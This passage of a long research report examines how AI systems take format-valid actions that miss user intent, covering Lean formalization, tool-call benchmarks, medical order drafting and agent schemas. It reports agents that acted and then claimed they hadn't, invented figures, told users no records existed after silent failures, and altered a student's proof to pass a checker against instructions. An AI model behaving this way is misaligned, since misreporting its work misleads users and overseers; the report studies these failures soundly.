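| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" has become "equal to" |
| Lean reads the notation differently than intended | 9 | A misplaced parenthesis |
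| The source itself contains a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The first, second and fifth rows cover 252 mistakes in which the source was clear but the translation was wrong. The other 39 occurred because the source was incomplete or wrong, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have prevented them.

The 291 are mistakes that somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. A later audit comes closer to one because it checked 100 statements drawn at random from those that weren't open problems. It found at least 14 unfaithful, even though the project requires reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to check every contribution. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove as written, and three made a weaker claim than intended.

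The project also runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on its statements. When AlphaProof proves or disproves an open problem, people inspect the result, and what they mostly find is a misstated problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote simpler checks and ran them on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. (The variants overlap, so these aren't error rates either.)

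Checks like these could catch the faulty matrix theorem because it has a counterexample, but they cannot reject a theorem that is true but differs from the intended one.

### Correct proofs of the wrong version

In November 2025, Aristotle proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 within hours, and Lean accepted the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, sometimes unclearly, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them on a website, had to choose the most sensible version of each. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on a Lean discussion forum. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not appear to apply to the harder version, which came from a 1996 paper.

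The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, though Aristotle's proof didn't need it. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. If so, his error carried over into the website, the Lean statement and the proof.

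Erdős problem 728, as written, has a trivial answer because a condition is missing. The problem is, roughly, to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, both a and b are larger than εn for a small positive number ε, and a + b exceeds n by more than a fixed multiple of log n. If a and b both equal n, the two products are the same, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large. The corrected statement rules this out by also requiring a + b to stay below n plus a larger multiple of log n.

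An AI proof announced on January 4, 2026 settled one version of Erdős problem 728. Two days later, Aristotle proved the version that mathematicians had by then agreed on. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature.

One way to avoid proving the wrong version is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that assigns these two jobs to different agents. The system compares the Lean statement and any new definitions with the original text, and starts work on the main proof only after the statement passes this review. The Formal Conjectures collection can serve the same purpose, because its statements exist before the proofs do. OpenAI used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, when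 it proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

Other projects now depend on the collection too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents a test of 68 Erdős problems, 50 of them from the collection. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18 statements, and warns that these may still contain errors because its staff aren't Lean experts.

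## How often do AI systems take valid actions that miss the intent?

Nobody has published this rate for AI systems in everyday use. The best evidence comes from tests for which researchers wrote down the right actions in advance. On a widely used test of tool calls, a strong model got about one in eight of the simplest requests wrong, and about one in five of those that came from users. On a test of medical orders drafted from conversations, the best system of 2025 matched roughly four orders in five. Neither figure exactly measures valid but wrong actions, because the tool-call figure includes calls that a schema would have rejected, and the medical test counts an order as matched even if the dose is wrong.

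### Scoring a tool call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool-call test in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each item gives a model a request and a description of the available functions. For single requests, the checker parses the model's call without running it. This produces an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and the checker compares each part with the expected answer. It ignores differences in spacing but counts a wrong value as an error.

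NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a guide to running such tests, describes a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco and New York. The model can call a weather function that takes a city and an optional unit, which defaults to Celsius. The expected answer is one call for each city. A model fails if it looks up only San Francisco, or looks up San Jose instead, although both mistakes would pass a schema check. The expected answer is itself debatable, because it leaves the unit at Celsius, and someone asking about two American cities may well want Fahrenheit.

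LLM Reference's *BFCL* reproduces scores from the official leaderboard, which the Berkeley team last updated on April 12, 2026. Single requests make up only 20% of the overall score. Web search and memory tasks make up 40%, conversations with several turns 30%, and requests that no available function fits 10%. The separate scores are more informative:

| Model | Single requests, written for the test | Single requests from users | No function fits | Several turns |
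|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 87.6% | 80.9% | 85.0% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 70.4% | 79.4% | 28.1% |

GLM-4.6 therefore failed 12.4% of the single requests written for the test and 19.1% of those from users. An automatic check would have caught some of these failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, including one that sorts tool-call errors into seven types. A schema check would catch four of them: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong data types and broken formatting. It would usually miss the other three, which are wrong values, missing calls and needless repeats. If the expected answers are right, GLM-4.6's rate of valid but wrong calls for these requests is no higher than its failure rate.

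These figures probably overstate the problem for the newest models, which the April leaderboard doesn't cover. LLM Reference lists a few scores that companies reported for their own models in the autumn, such as 61.4% for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and 62.4% for Sarvam-105B-1711. But these are overall scores, so they don't measure how often a single call was wrong. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the closest evidence is the mathematics test by Zhang and colleagues, where reviewers found few translation errors. It is unclear how well this result would carry over to tool calls, which often depend on a company's records and practices.

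### What happens when software enforces the format

In a book published in August 2026, Verma measured how much constrained decoding helps. Three small open models answered single BFCL requests with and without an enforced schema, 40 requests in each of five runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without the schema, and enforcing it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points.

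The same results can be split into three outcomes, assuming that a malformed call never counted as correct:

| Model | Malformed | Valid but not the expected call | Expected call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no schema enforced | 15.5% | 32.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, schema enforced | 0% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, either way | 0% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B, either way | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

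Before Verma enforced the schema, 31 of 200 Qwen3-8B calls were malformed. Enforcement made all the calls valid, but only 11 more were correct, so valid but wrong calls rose by 20. These are net changes, because Verma doesn't report what happened to individual calls. Feedback from Lean had a similar effect on mathematical statements, many of which went from failing Lean's check to passing it with the wrong meaning.

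The differences between scores in this table are more reliable than the scores themselves. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, scores 88.8% on the official leaderboard for single requests written for the test, so accuracy of 52% to 58% looks low even for small models. Verma's scoring or settings may have been stricter, in which case some of the "wrong" calls were fine.

Verma also tested whether the models refrained from calling a function when none fit the request. Mistral-7B called one anyway in 54% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 21% and Qwen3-8B in 8.5%. Mistral and Llama had almost the same accuracy on ordinary requests, so a developer looking only at that score would have missed the difference.

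Enforcing a format can even make the content worse. Verma gave three models 200 math word problems and compared free text, a request for JSON in the instructions, and JSON enforced by constrained decoding:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B's score fell 25.3 points when Verma enforced JSON instead of just requesting it, while Qwen3-8B's fell only 1.2. The drop varies so much between models that developers need to measure it on the one they plan to use. In a separate speed test, enforcement slowed Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

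A pilot experiment from March 2026 also found that a stricter format changed the type of error more than the amount. Sigdel and Baral gave a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, eight software troubleshooting tasks. They described the tools either in prose or as a schema containing the same information. The table gives the average number of errors per run:

| Type of error | Tools described in prose | Tools described by a schema |
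|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse (the call breaks the format) | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Execution failure (the call is valid but can't run) | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse (the call is valid but doesn't suit the task) | 0.93 | 3.03 |

The total number of errors barely changed, from about 6.9 per run to about 6.8. This is partly because only a valid call can count as semantic misuse, so a model that writes more valid calls has more chances to make that mistake. The model didn't solve a single task in 276 runs, so the pilot can't show how often a capable model picks the wrong action.

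### Records updated with the wrong meaning

Tool calls matter most when they change records that other people rely on. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company where 11 AI agents work in six departments, each with its own tools. The agents handle 300 tasks, such as updating a support ticket and then asking a colleague to email the people involved. For tasks that change records, software compares the company's databases before and after, and three language models use that evidence to vote on whether each agent did its part.

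In May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 62.0% of the tasks, the most of any of the 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7% and GPT-5.4 42.3%. Many failures had causes other than a wrong translation, such as an agent failing to pass on part of the job.

But Yu and colleagues also describe updates that went through but didn't match the request. One task asked for a change to an existing incident, INC_051. The agent searched for it with a function that expects a different kind of number, found nothing and created a new incident, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email and scheduled a meeting as if nothing had gone wrong, while the original incident stayed unchanged. The final summary included a note that INC_101 was "originally requested as INC_051", so an attentive reader could have noticed the error.

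Default values caused some of the other errors. An agent was supposed to link a help article to an incident as "applied", meaning that the article had solved the problem. It put the value in a field that didn't exist, so the system saved the link as "suggested". A schema that rejected unknown fields would have caught this error, but not the omission of an optional field, which left a software incident in the default category for general inquiries. Agents also assigned work to the wrong person and saved tasks as drafts when they should have been ready to start.

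A misreading can also cause a visible failure. One task introduced two people and then called one of them "the former". GPT-5.4 searched the staff records for someone named "Former Former", found nobody and stopped. If the company had employed someone with that name, the model might have submitted the incident in that person's name. Yu and colleagues present these errors as case studies and don't count them, so we don't know how many of the 38% of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed involved valid but wrong updates.

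### Medical orders from a conversation

The hospital equivalent of this test is drafting orders from a consultation. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public competition in this task. Each system received transcripts of simulated or staged consultations, averaging about 100 turns, and had to return a JSON list of orders, each with a description, a type (medication, lab, imaging or follow-up), an optional reason and the numbers of the transcript lines it came from. Medically trained annotators wrote the reference orders.

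Working out which orders a doctor wants takes interpretation. In one example, a doctor starts a patient on Lasix for heart failure, asks for a blood sugar test in about a month, and says to continue omeprazole for reflux. The reference orders include the Lasix and the test but not the omeprazole, because the patient already takes it and the doctor didn't explicitly renew the prescription. But if the patient had run out of tablets, a system that drafted a renewal would have been right. The reference order for the blood test also omits the one-month delay, and the format has no separate field for a date, a patient or a side of the body.

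To score a system, software pairs the system's orders with the reference orders whose descriptions share the most words. It then calculates a match score, which penalizes missing and invented orders but ignores the orders' content. The software scores descriptions and reasons by the words they share with the reference, and types and line numbers by whether they are correct. The final score is the average of the description, reason, type and line number scores.

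Counting shared words is a poor way to detect a wrong order. If the reference is "left knee MRI", the wrong description "right knee MRI" shares two of its three words and scores 67%. The correct description "left knee magnetic resonance imaging" scores only 50%, because the words "magnetic resonance imaging" don't appear in the reference.

The table gives the top three systems and the fifth, whose errors its developers analyzed in detail:

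| Rank | Model | Match | Description | Reason | Type | Line numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 66.8% | 29.5% | 81.5% | 63.0% | 60.2% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 64.1% | 41.3% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 73.4% | 58.0% | 35.6% | 71.6% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 | Llama 4 Scout | 55.5% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 50.9% | 41.3% | 37.8% |

The winner used constrained decoding and very detailed instructions. Its match score of 81.8% is an F1 score, which combines the share of drafted orders that match the reference with the share of reference orders that the system found. Very different systems can get the same F1 score. If the reference contains 100 orders, a system scores about 82% whether it drafts 69 of them and nothing else, or all 100 plus 44 that nobody asked for. These systems would pose quite different risks, because a clinician would have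 to add the missing orders in the first case and delete the invented ones in the second.

The number of orders behind these scores is also uncertain. The overview gives a total of 255 orders for the 100 test conversations, but this number seems to belong to an earlier set of 100 conversations from the same research group. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier set, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had match scores of 67% to 68%. The models sometimes merged several blood tests into a single order, which the scoring treated as an omission.

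### Which of these errors a schema would catch

Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, analyzed the errors of the system that came fifth:

| What the system drafted | What was wrong | Would a schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up by email in one month | The reference has only medication orders | No |
| A follow-up visit in two to three weeks | The doctor wanted a white blood cell count at that time | No |
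| "Complete blood work" | The order doesn't say when to do the test | No, because there is no date field |
| An order of the type "surgery" | The task allows only four types | Yes |
| An order without a description | The description is missing | Yes, if the field can't be empty |

On the final test, the system drafted roughly 427 orders. Twenty had no description and eight had a type that wasn't allowed, so a schema would have rejected at most 28, or 6.6%. Another 46 lacked line numbers, which a stricter schema could have required. Karim and Uzuner had already repaired small formatting errors and discarded outputs they couldn't repair, so the model's raw output was worse. They also found 11 descriptions with text that wasn't in the conversation. A schema can't detect these because finding them requires the transcript.

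Enforcing the schema during writing could have hidden some errors that checking against it afterward would have caught. A model that would otherwise write "surgery" but is limited to four types has to label the operation as one of them, perhaps a follow-up. The resulting order would be valid, so the error would be harder to notice than a forbidden type.

The human annotators didn't always agree on these orders either. Their agreement was 0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All the systems in the competition used models from 2025 or earlier, and there appear to be no published results on this task for models released in the second half of 2026.

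### Errors that begin in the transcript

The systems in the competition started from a written transcript, but software that listens to a real consultation can also mishear it. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how background noise affects the structured notes. They mixed noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic into recordings of 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio. A speech recognition model, Whisper, transcribed each version, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, turned the transcript into a JSON record that included symptoms, warning signs and a level of urgency. The instructions and settings stayed the same, so any difference between versions came from the noise.

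Mild noise doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% (37 consultations) to 27.2% (74), although it raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words relative to the length of the conversation. A note counted as unsafe if it contained at least one serious error, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number.

The word error rate weights every word equally, but some words matter far more than others. In one transcript, pain that had lasted "two hours" became pain that had lasted "two days". In another, a patient who got breathless after three or four flights of stairs was recorded as getting breathless after three or four steps. A third dropped the word "don't" from a patient's statement that they didn't see a rash. None of these errors would fail a format check. The level of urgency usually looked normal too, and under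 mild noise it matched the result from the clean recording in 93% of cases.

Background speech harmed the notes much more than steady noise did. With loud background speech, 91.5% of the notes were unsafe, and some included symptoms or drugs that nobody in the consultation had mentioned.

Jiang and colleagues then made the system support its most important entries with exact quotations from the transcript and delete those it couldn't support. At the highest noise level, this lowered the share of unsafe notes from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech and from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise. Neither this method nor any other check that compares an order with the transcript can detect a misheard word, because a misheard "two days" is still an exact quotation from the transcript.

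The comparison between quiet and noisy recordings is more convincing than the percentages. GPT-5.2 judged the notes against a reference that physicians had checked, and in the mathematics test the same model often rejected correct work. If it was too strict here, it was probably too strict with notes from both kinds of recording. The experiment measured errors in notes, which don't necessarily lead to wrong orders.

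### Why the rates can't be combined

It would be convenient to average these results into a single error rate, but they count different things:

| Source | Failure rate | Out of | Models and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Reference | 12.4% and 19.1% | Single requests, written for the test and from users | GLM-4.6, April 2026 |
| Verma | 42.5% to 45.5% | Valid calls, schema enforced | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, August 2026 |
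| Yu and colleagues | 38.0% | Tasks with several steps and agents | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 |
| Corbeil and colleagues | No simple rate (F1 of 81.8%) | Orders in 100 conversations | GPT-4, 2025 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13.6%, or 27.2% with mild noise | Notes from 272 consultations | Whisper and Qwen3-235B, June 2026 |

The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per call or per task. A system that gets 5% of its calls wrong will fail about 40% of tasks that require ten correct calls (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, if the errors are independent). Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in workflows with several stages, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78.3% of the stages but only 50.0% of the whole workflows.

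The scoring software can also distort a result. Verma excluded a fourth model because it wrote its calls in a format that the scorer couldn't read. The scorer marked those calls as invalid, and also credited the model with correctly not acting in 97.5% of the cases where no function fit. Both results were wrong and would have skewed any average that included them.

Even an accurate error rate applies only to the tools tested. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the release histories of 515 collections of tools for AI agents and found that developers had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. When the team simulated such changes, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. A company that tests its agent once and then updates the agent's tools may no longer know the error rate.

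When papers report different results for the same test, Albayaydh and colleagues give a range, since a single average would hide the disagreement without resolving it. For a particular system, the most useful number would come from its own users' requests, with valid but wrong actions counted separately.

### Systems already in use

Commercial software, including Oracle's by February 2026, already drafts orders from overheard consultations. No published study measures how often these deployed systems draft wrong orders, how many of those orders clinicians correct, or how many reach patients.

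Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, propose auditing medical scribes after release, much as medical devices are monitored, with speech from a realistic range of patients and clinicians. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that most evaluations stop at the first draft. After a clinician signs a note, other people and AI tools may copy or summarize it, so a small error can spread through the patient's record. If a misheard "two days" ends up in the record, a system that later drafts an order from it could follow the record exactly and still get the order wrong.

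## Why does a model choose a valid action that nobody asked for?

Researchers have traced individual cases of this mistake to at least five causes. A model may choose one of several possible readings of a request, make up a value for a required field, use a word the tool doesn't recognize, or change its output until it passes a check. Sometimes the model's call is correct, but other software changes it before it reaches the tool. One mistake can have several of these causes.

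### Picking one reading of the request

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "email Alex about the launch", and the address book contains two people named Alex. The agent searches for the name, finds both, picks one and calls the email tool with that person's address. The tool is right and the address exists, so the message goes out, possibly to the wrong Alex, and the user sees no sign that the agent had to choose.

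*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 tasks built around mix-ups like this one, involving people, documents, meetings, customer accounts and support tickets. Agents that acted directly never picked the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Everyday rates are probably lower, because Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks to contain records that are easy to confuse. They also counted any action on an ambiguous request as wrong, even if the agent guessed correctly.

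Models often go ahead with a request even though they can recognize that it is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. The contrast is a little weaker than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, since human raters reward answers that seem helpful, but they didn't test this.

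Newer models have the same weakness when they can take actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task is complete, and the other has a flaw that should make the agent stop or ask. For example, "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the complete versions correctly, but 59.1% of the flawed ones. For ambiguous requests, the gap was 37 percentage points. A model that could do the complete version of a task was no more likely to stop at the flawed one, so better task skills alone may not solve the problem.

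Not every failure to stop led to a wrong action. In 17.8% of the runs with a flawed task, the agent held back but didn't explain why or ask a question. In 19.7% it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it went ahead and then claimed it hadn't.

Agents could ask for clarification more often, but this can make them less accurate. On ambiguous database questions, *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that a strategy of asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation, but accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.7%.

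### Filling in a value that the person never gave

A form can require a value that the user didn't mention and the model has no way of knowing. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes what happened when an agent at Siemens answered questions about a simulated factory:

1. A user asked about defect trends at the bonding station.
2. The query tool required a station identifier and accepted any text.
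3. The model, Qwen3-32B, wrote "BOND-1". The station's real identifier was S4.
4. The database had no records for BOND-1, so it returned an empty result.
5. The agent took this to mean "no failures recorded" and reported that the station's quality was excellent.

In fact, the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan then gave the model 72 ordinary questions about six simulated businesses, including a drug factory and a warehouse. The model invented an identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), with plausible names such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" and "PICK-ZONE-A". Only 14 calls returned the correct result. It is unclear what happened in the other 58, because the paper's text says that 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results, while its results table lists those 27 calls separately. Only the table's version adds up to 72. When the tool listed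 the valid identifiers with information about each one, all 72 calls were correct.

Mathematical statements can also require a missing value. A competition problem might be to find the remainder when 2²⁰²⁶ is divided by 1,000. A theorem has to state a claim, so the obvious translation into Lean has to include the answer. In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model translate 300 competition problems without their solutions, nearly all of which involved finding something unknown. When the model translated each problem in one step, it put a guessed answer into 72.6% of its theorems.

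Sage, the team's own system, splits the translation into stages, and its output states only that an answer exists. This reduced guessed answers to 2.7%, but a prover can now show that an answer exists without working it out. If the question asks for a remainder, for example, the prover only has to show that every whole number leaves one. The translator could instead leave a placeholder for the answer, which would preserve the question, but somebody would have to edit the statement before proving it.

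Some models fill in fields that the task doesn't need. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a search tool with 20 fields for tasks that needed only three. In every call, two models filled in a field whose value they couldn't know, such as the code that tells a service which page of results to send. Five other models never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, although the tool's documentation mentions no such option. When the researchers removed the 17 irrelevant fields, the models filled in exactly three on average. Hiding unneeded fields is therefore a simple way to prevent some invented values.

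### Using a word the tool doesn't recognize

A model can also know exactly what the user wants but use a different word for it than the tool does. Li and colleagues sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. The service writes a company size of 51 to 200 employees as "51,200", and its term for a vice president is "vp":

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
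|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not given | 160,884 |

The service reported success all four times. The second result makes it look as if companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third is more misleading because it looks like a normal list. It contains as many people as the search that didn't specify a company size, so the service must have ignored the hyphenated range.

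One response isn't enough to reveal such a failure, so the researchers compared three calls:

1. They called the service without the field they were testing.
2. They added the field with a valid value.
3. They replaced that value with an altered one, such as a synonym or a different format.

They then compared the number of results and the first five rows. If the altered value gave the same results as the valid one, the service had treated the two as equivalent. If it gave the same results as the call without the field, the service had ignored it. An empty result meant the service had searched for a term it didn't use, and any other result meant it had treated the value as something else. The researchers left out fields where even a valid value made no difference, and repeated the first call to check that the results were stable.

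Services from 27 vendors correctly interpreted 47 of the 219 altered requests that were scored. Of the rest, 111 broke a rule that the schema stated in machine-readable form, and all of them produced an error message. The other 61 broke a rule that appeared only in the written description, and 44 of these failed without one.

The perfect score for machine-readable rules is less surprising than it sounds, because any program that can read a rule can enforce it. The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many services through one interface and checks each request against the schema. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they show what vendors do with wrong values that nobody has checked.

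To find out how common such gaps are, Li and colleagues audited 721,320 parameters (the fields a program can fill in) from 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, such as a list of permitted values, a format or a numeric limit. Not all the others are faulty, since a field for a person's name doesn't need a list. Only 0.3% of the public parameters, and 2.4% of those available through Monid, had a list of terms that existed only in prose, as in the search for vice presidents. But 40.1% of the public documents had at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema, so an agent that uses many services will probably encounter one.

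People affiliated with Monid wrote the paper, and its results give good reason to use validators like the one Monid runs. The audit included the public documents so that it wouldn't depend on Monid's own schemas. The live tests did depend on Monid's service, and they covered only cheap, read-only requests.

Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. The hardest field was a department filter whose description gave only one of its 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. The service accepted "hr" for human resources and "it" for information security, but returned nothing for "human_resources" or "security". All 88 attempts to use this filter failed. When a description listed all or most of the terms, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. The models could also choose the correct terms without a description if the terms were common knowledge. On another service, they all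 used the correct two-letter language codes, although the documentation listed none.

The researchers also let the agents see the results and try again before answering. In 94 of these conversations, the last search returned no results. The agents had tried a different value in only 11 of them (12%), without finding one that worked. Agents looking for information security staff tried sensible synonyms such as "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but never "it". One agent removed its filter and received 42.6 million records.

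In 41% of the 94 conversations, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a number. One agent reported that nobody works in human resources at American companies. Li and colleagues say that the agents detected 12% of the silent failures, but they counted a failure as detected only if the agent tried again. Some agents warned the user that the filter value might be wrong but didn't try again, so the 12% detection rate is a better measure of attempted repairs than of awareness.

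### Changing the output until a checker accepts it

If software rejects a model's output, the model usually gets the error message and another try. In fixing the error, the model can remove what the user wrote. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps students in a linear algebra course at Berkeley check their proofs. Students write in ordinary language, and the system translates each step into Lean and shows whether it holds. The translation has to preserve mistakes, because otherwise the student never learns about them.

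Suppose a student forgets to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't fit. The model translates the step as written, and Lean rejects it because the product is undefined. After getting the error message, the model adds the missing transpose, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was incorrect. Lean accepts the new version, and the system can then prove it and put a green mark beside the student's incorrect step.

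Experts reviewed every step from 23 study sessions. The system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), where a faithful translation mattered most. In 12 cases, the cause was a repair like the added transpose. These numbers are small and come from one course.

The loop stops when the validator V(a, s) accepts an action. If the validator rejects every action that would satisfy the intent, the set I(r, c), the loop must either fail or end with an action outside that set. For example, when a student writes an undefined product, Lean will accept no faithful translation of it, so each further attempt is another chance to produce an unfaithful one.

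Repair can also reduce faithfulness when a good translation does exist, because the model may find it easier to drop a condition than to express it correctly. Hirtz and colleagues measured the overall effect by running the same model on their 300 problems with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful | Compiled but not judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
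| Lean's error messages | 95.7% | 42.7% | 53.0% |
| Error messages and comments on meaning | 94.7% | 50.3% | 44.4% |

Lean's error messages helped the model produce more faithful statements, but most of the newly compiling ones failed the test of meaning. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern with textbook theorems. The last column overstates the problem, because the judge, another language model, tended to reject translations that claimed only that an answer exists. When the model received a worked solution with each problem, the share of problems whose statements compiled but failed the test grew much less, from 15.3% to 20.0%. Feedback from a checker seems to be most harmful when the model lacks the information it needs for a good translation.

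### Software that changes the call

A model usually reaches a tool through an adapter, which is software that turns the model's call into an action. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 open-source agents that click, type and scroll on a screen as a person would. In one agent, autoMate, the model issues a call to scroll by 200 pixels. The software accepts the call because its format is right, but the adapter replaces 200 with a system value of 500. The page scrolls too far, and the model may then look for a button that is no longer in view. Another agent's adapter adds irrelevant text to a short search query.

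Shao and colleagues found errors of this kind in a quarter of the agents, but these errors make up only about 17 of the 335 failures they collected, which also include crashes and endless loops. Across all types, 119 failures led to wrong behavior without stopping the program. The collection can't show how often users encounter these problems, because the researchers confirmed 99 failures from bug reports and then searched the other agents for the same mistakes. The total mainly shows that many developers make these mistakes.

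A reviewer can't find an adapter error by comparing the user's request with the model's call, because the two match. Without a record of what the software did, the reviewer can easily blame the model. The people-search service that ignored "51-200" creates a similar problem, since the call includes the company size the user asked for but the results don't reflect it.

### Would tighter schemas solve the problem?

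Li and colleagues recommend fixing mismatched vocabularies by listing the permitted values in the schema. When they did this for the department filter, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The list showed the models which terms to use, and they chose a value outside such a list in only 3 of 395 calls. It also let the validator reject any other value and return the permitted ones, so that the model could correct itself.

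But the 0 of 89 appears to count only searches that failed silently, and a successful search can still find the wrong people. One of the test requests was for engineers, but the terms the researchers recovered for the department filter don't include engineering. A model limited to those terms would have to pick a related one, such as "it" or "product", and would get a list of real people, many of them with other jobs. The three-call test can't detect this because it compares the results with one another, not with the request.

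The researchers observed such a substitution in a search for cars. The documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got ordinary used cars. The service also had a code for certified cars, and the substitutions stopped once the schema listed it. Adding the code worked only because the service had a category for what the user wanted. When a service has no such category, a strict list of options can hide the mismatch between the request and the option the model chooses.

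Stricter checks can also cause errors. Lean's rules are far stricter than those of a typical JSON schema. The student had left out a transpose, and that mistake disappeared because Lean wouldn't accept the product without it. A format that allowed any text would have kept the mistake. A schema also doesn't help if an adapter changes the value after the check. Limits can miss errors too, since a scrolling limit that allows 200 pixels may well allow 500.

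A list of permitted values also doesn't show which one the user meant, as with Mrs. Ortiz's left and right knees. Chethan expects that a plain list of station identifiers would have prevented most of the invented ones. This is probably right, but the experiment didn't test it, because each identifier came with a description. A model given only the options S1 to S6 still has no way to identify the bonding station. If it guessed S3, which is the riveting station in Chethan's aircraft factory, the user would get real riveting defect figures labeled as bonding, and would have less reason to doubt them than an empty result.

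## Can software detect a wrong translation before it runs?

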